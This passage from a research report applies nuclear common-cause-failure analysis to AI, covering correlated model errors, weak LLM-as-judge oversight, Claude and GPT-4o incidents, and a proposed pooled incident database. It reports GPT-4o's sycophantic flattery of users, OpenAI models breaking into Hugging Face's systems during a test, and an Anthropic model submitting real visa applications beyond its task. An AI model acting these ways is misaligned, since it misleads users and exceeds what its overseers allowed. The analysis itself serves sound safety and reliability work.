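An analyst who knew about the rented data centre would model it separately, as nuclear analysts do with shared service water.

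### How often different models make the same mistake

The direct way to look for shared faults is to give many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random choices would have matched 13 percent of the time on the first, where most questions had ten options, and 33 percent on the second.

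Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two strangers would often choose the same one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) accounts for the difficulty of the questions. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators was used as the correct answer.

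The nine models were each wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on the same item about once in 25,000 items, but this happened on 51 of the 1,000. The majority vote was right on 72 percent of the items, no better than the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters would have reached about 94 percent, even if the hard items were as hard for them as for the real models. Shared difficulty explained only 7 percent of that gap, or 13.5 percent with a finer scale of difficulty.

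A formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), gives the number of independent votes equivalent to a panel of k models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar models cannot raise this figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8.

The same results give an alpha factor, here the share of failure events in which the whole group failed. At least one model erred on 710 items and all nine erred on 51, so the share is about 7 percent. For American pumps that come in pairs it is about 1 percent, even though only two pumps have to fail. The comparison is rough, because ICDE would want evidence of a common cause for each of the 51. There is some evidence, since about half of the errors on those items came from models that labelled them contradictions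 when most annotators didn't. But a third of those items were among the ones annotators disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" are probably defensible readings.

Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. A user who doesn't know in advance which model is best may still gain from voting.

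*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This probably overstates how far the models share a fault, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, and because the human figures come from a different source.

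Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together also seems to apply to programs written by models. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an experiment by Ron and colleagues found that voting among three such programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. That is a threefold reduction, compared with 18-fold for the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting achieved less than half the gain that independent programs would have given. Using different models helped far more than using different programming languages or instructions. Even so, the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 that the better of the two reached alone.

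### Whether stronger models share more errors

More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for ten judges built from five weaker models that anyone can download.

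These figures give something like a beta factor. If two components each fail with probability q and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the second fails with probability q + ρ(1 − q) when the first has failed. With q at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, this is about 0.6. Shorthill and colleagues estimated a beta factor of 0.43 for identical shutdown software, and the value for American pumps is about 0.02. Voting among the three models cut their error rate only from 8 to 6.7 percent, while it would have fallen to 1.8 percent if their errors had been independent.

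Mistakes in the reference answers could explain much of this. Suppose the reference is wrong on 4 percent of items and each model independently errs on another 4 percent. Each model would then score about 92 percent, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46 even though the models shared no fault. Under the same assumption, the correlation between a strong model and one that is right two thirds of the time would be about 0.09. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.07.

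It doesn't explain everything. If it did, the majority vote would have matched the reference on 96 percent of the items instead of 93. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors hardly changed the correlation for the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels matter little. Experts would have to recheck the items that all three strong models got "wrong".

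Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models. They measured similarity as (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of ten-option questions would agree on 81 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is 0.47. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

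Kim and colleagues estimated how much accuracy and shared developers each contribute to models making the same errors. On the first leaderboard, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 40 percent of the time. A shared company added 7 percentage points and a shared architecture added 8, while accuracy one standard deviation above average in both models added only 5. On the second leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy added 13 or 14 points to a base of 60 percent, and a shared company added 2. The first leaderboard may contain more models built on one another, which would make a shared company or architecture matter more there.

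The measured features explained between 34 and 61 percent of the variation between pairs of models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they fail independently. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring diversity from models' behaviour instead, using 38 models' repeated answers to 100 open-ended prompts. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) also concludes from Knight and Leveson's experiment that groups of AI agents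 need measured diversity.

Strong and weak models get different items wrong. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the number of independent votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right on 91.5 percent of items, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. A less diverse panel may therefore give more correct answers.

### When one model checks another

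A checker that shares the writer's mistaken belief will approve the mistake. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine models judge whether other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges, after controlling for the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers.

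In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. An engineer who relied on the large model's grades to choose between the two would have picked the worse one.

Kim and colleagues found that judge models generally overrate models less accurate than themselves. This makes checking least reliable when an expensive model supervises a cheap one, which is a common arrangement. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that a judge and a model may agree because they reason well independently or because they learned the same errors, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

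A newer model can sometimes catch what an older one misses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its programming tool that passed several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code and its full context to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. One case can't establish how often this happens.

### People whom every system fails

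Employers who screen applicants with AI don't act as each other's backup, but an applicant needs only one of them to offer an interview. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 60 résumés and 20 models. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had chosen applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer was instead assigned a random model, about 20 percent got none.

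*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes dividing the observed rate of such exclusion by the rate expected if the systems were independent. Here the ratio is about 60, but it is a poor measure of harm, because an employer that rejects an unsuitable applicant has made no mistake. Under ICDE's definition, only rejections of applicants who deserved an interview would count.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a monoculture raises the risk of exclusion. They also argue that one could combine many different algorithms into an ensemble that performs at least as well as the separate ones, and often better. Simulations by Kim and colleagues give their view some support, because when vacancies were limited, hired applicants got jobs they ranked higher if all employers used one model. But an ensemble doesn't help an applicant whom nearly all of its algorithms misjudge.

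### Coupling factors

ICDE separates the root cause from the coupling factor, and coding AI events requires the same distinction. If a popular website gives a wrong date and two models repeat it, the website's error is the root cause and the overlap in the models' training data is the coupling factor. The table lists candidate coupling factors, with the nearest ICDE code for each.

| Coupling factor | Nearest ICDE code | Example |
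|---|---|---|
| Base model | Component design (HC) | Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong |
| Training data | Manufacturing quality (HQ) | Nine models from several vendors made broadly the same coding errors |
| Model version | Component design (HC) | A writer and a checker that both run on GPT-4o change together when OpenAI updates it |
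| System prompt | Operating procedure (OP) | One new instruction made several versions of Claude worse at programming |
| Hosting provider | External environment (EE) | A wrong server setting corrupted the output of three Claude models |
| Evaluation method | Maintenance or test procedure (OMP) | Two models that saw a test's questions during training both pass it too easily |
| Shared documents or tools | Internal environment (EI) | Models from different companies read the same faulty search index |

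A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator gives a model before the user's first message. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed the models in its programming tool to keep text between steps to 25 words or fewer and final answers to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader test then showed a 3 percent drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. If a company had used one version to check the other's work, both the model doing the work and the model checking it would have performed slightly worse.

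Shared documents are easy to overlook as a common cause of failure because they are not part of the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that models with entirely different origins still fail together if they rely on the same corrupted evidence. Choosing models from more companies would not prevent this.

Evaluation lets the same fault through in all the models, as an inadequate test procedure does for pumps. Unlike the other factors, it doesn't usually introduce the fault.

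### Two events in ICDE's fields

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

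OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

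The second event is one of three faults that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of Anthropic's technical account, describes a wrong setting on servers with Google's AI chips. From 25 August, Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but not customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

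The codes below assume a customer that had the three Claude models check one another.

| Field | GPT-4o update | Claude output corruption | Does the field transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed population | One model, so no group | Three models | Only with the customer's own records |
| Failure mode | Excessive agreement with users | Corrupted text and code | Needs new codes |
| Root cause | D (design) or H (human actions) | H, or D | Yes |
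| Coupling factor | None | EE (external environment), for the shared servers | Needs new codes |
| Impairment vector | D (degraded) | DDD | Needs a new definition |
| Shared cause factor | Not applicable | High | Yes |
| Time factor | Not applicable | High | Needs a new interval |
| Detection method | DE (real demand) | DE | Yes |
| Corrective action | F (test policies) | F | Yes, with a code for returning to an old version |

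The GPT-4o update is not an ICDE event, because it impaired only one component. A coder could count the previous version of GPT-4o as a spare, since OpenAI ended the problem by returning to it. The impairment vector would then be DW, which still has only one impaired component and so falls outside the definition.

The vector DDD makes the Claude event a complete impairment, but the fault would rarely have defeated the customer's checks. If it corrupted 1 percent of each model's answers at random, two models would both produce corrupted text on the same task once in 10,000 tasks. In Kohli's panel, by contrast, the models' errors fell on the same items. An AI record therefore needs a field for whether the same inputs trigger the fault in every component.

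The time factor needs changing because ICDE measures it against the interval between tests, and a provider may test a model continuously or only before release. A workable rule would be to code the factor High if the impaired periods overlap. When several models answer the same question, their errors coincide by definition, so the factor adds no information.

### What "degraded" means for a model's answers

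A model can complete a task for one user and fail at it for the next, so a single-letter code such as D (degraded) does not record this important difference.

The first Claude fault shows the difficulty. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose. The misdirected share peaked at 16 percent on Anthropic's own service, in the worst hour on 31 August, and at 0.18 percent on Amazon's. A customer that used Anthropic's service with Amazon's as a fallback might code this as DI. Under the usual weights of 0.5 for degraded and 0.1 for incipient, both services would fail together on 5 percent of demands. If a quarter of the misdirected requests got a wrong answer, the peak failure rates would be 4 percent and 0.045 percent, and both services would fail together on about 2 in 100,000 demands, so the DI code would overstate the risk nearly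 3,000-fold.

Measured failure probabilities for a stated task would be better than the letters. The coder would give the share of requests affected, the share of those that produced an unacceptable answer, and the normal error rate for comparison. Providers can measure these by replaying sample requests, which is not possible for a pump that failed years ago. For sycophancy, someone would first have to decide how much agreement is too much, which is difficult because a reply that is polite to one person may be dangerous to another.

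Averages can also mislead, because once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went to the same one. About 30 percent of the users of Anthropic's programming tool had at least one message misdirected, and for some of them Sonnet 4 may have been impaired for a whole session.

### Where two coders would differ

A coder could give the root cause of the GPT-4o event as D, based on the training changes, or as H, based on the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts. ICDE's rule of choosing the most readily identifiable cause favours D. H may be the more useful code, because OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

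Coders could also disagree about which models a fault affected. The third Claude fault came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, and sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident record the company updated as it investigated, lists both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected. The later postmortem confirms the effect only for Haiku 3.5 and calls it likely for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Engineers couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

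A coder relying on the incident record would enter D for Sonnet 4, while one relying on the postmortem would follow ICDE's rule for precautionary replacements and enter I. The vector for Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 would therefore be DDD or DID. Both are complete impairments, but under the usual weights the chance that all three fail is 12.5 percent for DDD and 2.5 percent for DID.

Sources also differ on how long the compiler fault lasted. The incident record gives 26 August to 5 September, while InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The difference matters little for the time factor, but it would change the exposure, especially because each model version counts as a new population.

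Coders would disagree most about what to count as the group. One might treat the affected models as the components, another the three types of chip on which Anthropic runs Claude, and a third the services of Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Which choice fits depends on what kind of backup a customer has. The provider knows the cause but not what its customers used as a backup, so neither the provider nor a customer can complete the record alone.

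### COMPSIS causes that recur

Several causes from the COMPSIS records reappear in these events. In the nuclear measurement card case, the new driver misread large numbers because it treated them as signed. Claude's compiler fault also involved number formats, because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and the two could give different results for which word was most probable.

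Both faults got through because somebody changed a program without foreseeing all the effects. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related bug. The workaround also hid the compiler fault, and they removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The NEA's advice to work out which items a change will affect applies here but might not have helped, since nobody knew that the workaround was hiding a second fault.

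Errors in configuration data also recur. A server setting caused the corrupted output, and the misdirected requests resemble the COMPSIS event in which a wrong address locked a component. In each case the program could have been correct.

Gaps in testing are also common to both. OpenAI's tests didn't cover sycophancy, and the tests of the German limitation system apparently didn't cover the loss of four detectors. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the Claude faults, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

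The GPT-4o event differs from the COMPSIS cases of weak requirements because OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to lines of code in a trained model, so engineers have to rely mainly on tests of its behaviour.

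## Setting up a pooled database of AI failures

By late 2026, governments and AI companies were collecting several kinds of reports on AI failures. None of the main schemes seems to require figures on how much people use the models, so outsiders can't turn the reports into failure rates. Chatri and colleagues draw a useful checklist of four conditions from ICDE's history: enough members, more detail than public reports contain, legal protection and long-term commitment. AI has met each condition only in part, and is furthest behind on detail.

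### Enough members

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the closest thing to a pooled database of AI failures. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information voluntarily. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), six developers take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This participation compares well with ICDE's nine countries, because the six companies make many of the most widely used models.

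The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A mistake that several models share might count as a vulnerability, but usage figures fit none of the three categories.

Some important developers are missing. The six don't include any Chinese company or xAI, although xAI signed safety commitments at the White House with five other companies in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Models that people download and run themselves are even harder to cover, because their developers don't see what happens to them. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and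 downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

Regulators have not pooled their reports either. California, New York and Illinois have laws on incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, but each state collects its own reports. California's law lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That list doesn't include other countries' regulators, so California might have to amend the law before joining an exchange like the NEA's.

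### Finer detail than public reports

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It has no fields for the cause, the model version or other models with the same fault.

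New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Its definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the definition covers loss of control or tampering with a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Neither the sycophantic update to GPT-4o nor the corrupted answers from Claude seems to come near this threshold. ICDE would hold very few records if it accepted only nuclear events of comparable severity.

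The best-known AI incident of 2026 also fell below the threshold. In July, during a security test with weak safeguards, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach didn't have to be reported under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

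The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. The OECD, the NEA's parent organisation, has a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which gives countries a shared list of fields but doesn't require anyone to fill them in.

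Governments may soon ask for more incident reporting. In November 2026 a state report recommended that California expand it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and is designing a process for doing so, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

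Companies already have the detailed information that a database needs. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Matias and Zhang report that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is the best evidence so far that pooling would help, since one company's account apparently led others to search their own records.

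### Legal protection

SB 53 exempts incident reports from requests under California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The Frontier Model Forum has legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Its members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety and security.

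These rules keep information from the public and competitors, but they don't protect a company from lawsuits over what it reports. In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 also lets the Attorney General share incident reports, so the office that sues developers can handle their confidential reports. In New York, the office that receives reports may also share them with the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

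The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits. Its members would benefit from immunity, so it has an interest in saying this, but nuclear operators raise the same concern. A reasonable compromise, which would need legislation, would bar regulators and plaintiffs from using records submitted to the pool as evidence while letting them investigate the incidents by other means.

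### Commitment over many years

ICDE has run for 28 years under the NEA, while the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is less than two years old. The White House commitments had no enforcement mechanism.

State law offers more stability. California must produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year from January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* already lists due dates up to 2038. New York will charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A pool could raise money the same way, without asking members to renew their contributions every few years.

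Federal policy could still interrupt data collection. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, even one that doesn't require reporting to the state. If California did so, it could receive fewer reports because the information would go to the federal government instead.

### Members and operator

Regulators are the natural members for an exchange meant to last, because they can compel companies to report and don't lose interest when a product fails. But they have only the information companies give them, and it is the developers who have the logs and test results and employ the engineers who understand them.

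A pool run by companies alone would probably start sooner. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body could conceivably host a database, and its members would then decide what the public learns about their own products. ICDE's coordinators have similar power, but most of them work for regulators rather than for companies with products to sell.

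It is better for companies to supply the records and for public bodies to hold seats on the board. Spain had a similar arrangement in ICDE, where its regulator had an agreement with the electricity companies. Cloud platforms and large customers should also join the database, because a developer doesn't know which rival model a customer uses as a backup.

The operating agent should be neither a developer nor an agency that can sue one. In American aviation, for example, pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. California's new law on independent organisations that assess AI systems may produce suitable candidates, though a firm that sells assessments to developers would have a reason not to offend them.

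### Access, secrecy and near misses

ICDE gives members access to its data if they submit complete data of their own, however few events they have, and this rule would suit a database of AI failures well. A small developer that submitted all its records on coding agents for the first half of 2027 could see everyone else's for the same months. Large developers might resent giving a rival hundreds of records in return for five, but the United States accepted a similarly uneven exchange with the Netherlands.

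An AI database needs a stricter definition of "complete" than ICDE's. A plant's maintenance file is limited, while a developer may hold billions of conversations and have checked only a few. Each member should therefore state which logs it searched, how it searched them, and what fraction of its logs that covered. Developers of downloadable models couldn't meet this standard, so the companies that host those models would have to contribute instead.

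Keeping full event records private is easier to justify for some AI failures than for pump failures, because an account of how somebody defeated a safeguard also shows others how to do it. It is harder to justify for ordinary faults, which Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly under their own names. The pool could publish each event's codes after six months, without the written description. Outsiders could then at least repeat the counts, which they can't do from ICDE's published totals.

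The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should be shared voluntarily, because a broad legal duty to report would bury the serious cases and discourage openness. That makes sense for a law, but a failure rate can't be calculated from a database of purely voluntary reports, since nobody knows how many cases the members left out. ICDE avoids this problem by requiring complete reporting from its members, though joining is voluntary.

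Near misses are worth collecting because they are likely to make up most of the data. About four fifths of ICDE's events were milder than a partial common-cause failure. Hoefer describes a recent AI near miss. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August 2026 it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

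The pool should also take short records of failures that affected only one model, even though ICDE excludes single failures. If two developers each report an odd fault in the same week, the operating agent might notice that a shared tool or data source caused both, which neither developer could tell alone.

### Counting how much people use a model

COMPSIS never recorded exposure, which would be harder to measure for AI systems than for the components in ICDE. Group-years are a workable unit for pumps, but a popular AI model may run as thousands of copies with identical faults, and no single unit of exposure suits every kind of failure.

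| Unit | What it counts | Failures it suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Each message sent to a model | Random faults in single answers, such as corrupted text | A one-line question counts as much as a long contract |
| Agent tasks | Each job, from the user's instruction until the agent stops or a person takes over | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Developers may divide work into tasks differently |
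| Deployment-months | Each month that one version of a model is available | Faults that every copy shares from training | Ignores the number of users |
| Changes | Each update to a model, its instructions or its servers | Faults that an update introduces | Updates vary greatly in size |
| Joint tasks | Each task on which one model checks or backs up another | CCFs | Mostly known only to customers |

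ICDE has no count of plant modifications, but an AI database could count changes because software companies normally log every update. Estimating how often backup models fail together in real use would require a count of joint tasks, the closest equivalent of group-years.

In an invented example, two developers each report 12 incidents in a year in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. One developer's model, A, is mainly a chatbot, and the other's, B, mainly does programming.

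| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 12 |
| Requests | 40 billion | 2 billion |
| Agent tasks | 20 million | 60 million |
| Deployment-months | 12 | 24 |
| Agent tasks searched for incidents | 20 million | 6 million |
| Incidents per billion requests | 0.3 | 6 |
| Incidents per million agent tasks | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Incidents per deployment-month | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per million tasks searched | 0.6 | 2 |

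A has three times as many incidents per agent task as B. B looks 20 times worse per request, but most of A's requests are conversations in which it can't take any action, so agent tasks are the fairer unit. The threefold difference is unlikely to be chance. If the models were equally reliable, A would have 6 of the 24 incidents on average, and 12 or more only about once in 140 cases.

The comparison reverses again when only the tasks each developer checked are counted. A's developer checked every task, while B's checked one in ten, and B's 12 incidents all came from that tenth. B's rate is then more than three times A's. ICDE applies the same principle with its observation periods. Without this rule, the developer that looked least carefully would appear to have the safest model.

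### Why developers might refuse the figures

Developers hold most of these numbers, and cloud platforms hold them for the models they sell on behalf of others. Both have reasons to keep them private. The number of requests is a good guide to sales, and competitors who exchange sales volumes can break competition law. A plaintiff could also use a named model's failure rate. Duball reports that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its planned share offering. The fraction of tasks searched may be the most awkward figure to share, because it reveals how little a company checks. The fraction could be low for a good reason, though, since some business customers don't allow developers to read their data.

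Members could give the figures only to the operating agent, which would calculate the rates and share only those with other members. They could also report broad ranges. If A's developer reported between 10 and 30 million tasks searched, and B's between 3 and 10 million, using the geometric midpoint of each range would give 0.7 and 2.2 incidents per million, compared with true rates of 0.6 and 2. With ranges this wide, the estimated rate is off by at most a factor of about 1.8, which is tolerable when the real differences may be larger.

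The access rule is the strongest way to get exposure figures, provided that a record without them counts as incomplete. Regulators may also be able to get these figures. New York's new office can write rules that require more information after an incident, and it could ask how much people had used the model.

### Signs that the database is failing

Both nuclear projects had problems that their members could have measured early. COMPSIS, for example, did not include France or Canada, or Japan after 2007. An AI pool should publish an estimate of the share of all agent tasks that its members handle. If that share falls because users move to downloadable models or to companies outside the pool, the pooled failure rates will become less representative of the models in use, even if every member reports faithfully.

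Another sign is empty cause fields, which were common in COMPSIS and in the American records that Liu and colleagues studied. The AI laws could lead to the same problem, because their deadlines are short and a later, fuller report is optional. A pool could ask for a brief notice within days and require a cause report within 90 days, then track how many records still have no cause after that.

Slow publication would do more damage in AI than in the nuclear industry, where a pump may stay in service for decades. California's first summary is due a year after its law took effect, and New York's is due in January 2028. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. An engineer who wants to avoid a fault another developer has just found needs a description of it within weeks.

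### Objections

With about six developers, removing names hides very little. A record that mentions three models on Google's chips and corrupted Thai characters would identify Anthropic. But ICDE protects its data mainly by limiting access, not by anonymity. An AI pool could do the same, and could withhold even an event's codes until it has several similar events. Courts could still order a company to produce its own files, which no form of anonymity would prevent.

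Speed is a more serious objection. Developers replace their models much faster than ICDE publishes its reports, so a failure rate for a particular version would usually be out of date by the time it was published. The exchange could run much faster because developers keep their logs electronically, which partly answers the objection. Language models could do much of the initial coding of failures. However, Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, which is a reason to have people check a sample.

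The causes of failures also last longer than individual versions of a system, as the similar number-format errors in a nuclear plant and in Claude's compiler suggest. The pool could probably also be used to estimate how often a model misses errors when it checks the work of another model from the same company. That rate may change more slowly than the models do.

For ordinary wrong answers, giving every model the same questions each month and measuring how often they fail together works better than a pooled database. It is cheap, the results are current, and the number of questions each model is asked is known exactly. But somebody has to think of the test first, and nobody did for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Members could use the database to find such gaps and turn each new kind of incident into a test that every developer runs before its next release.
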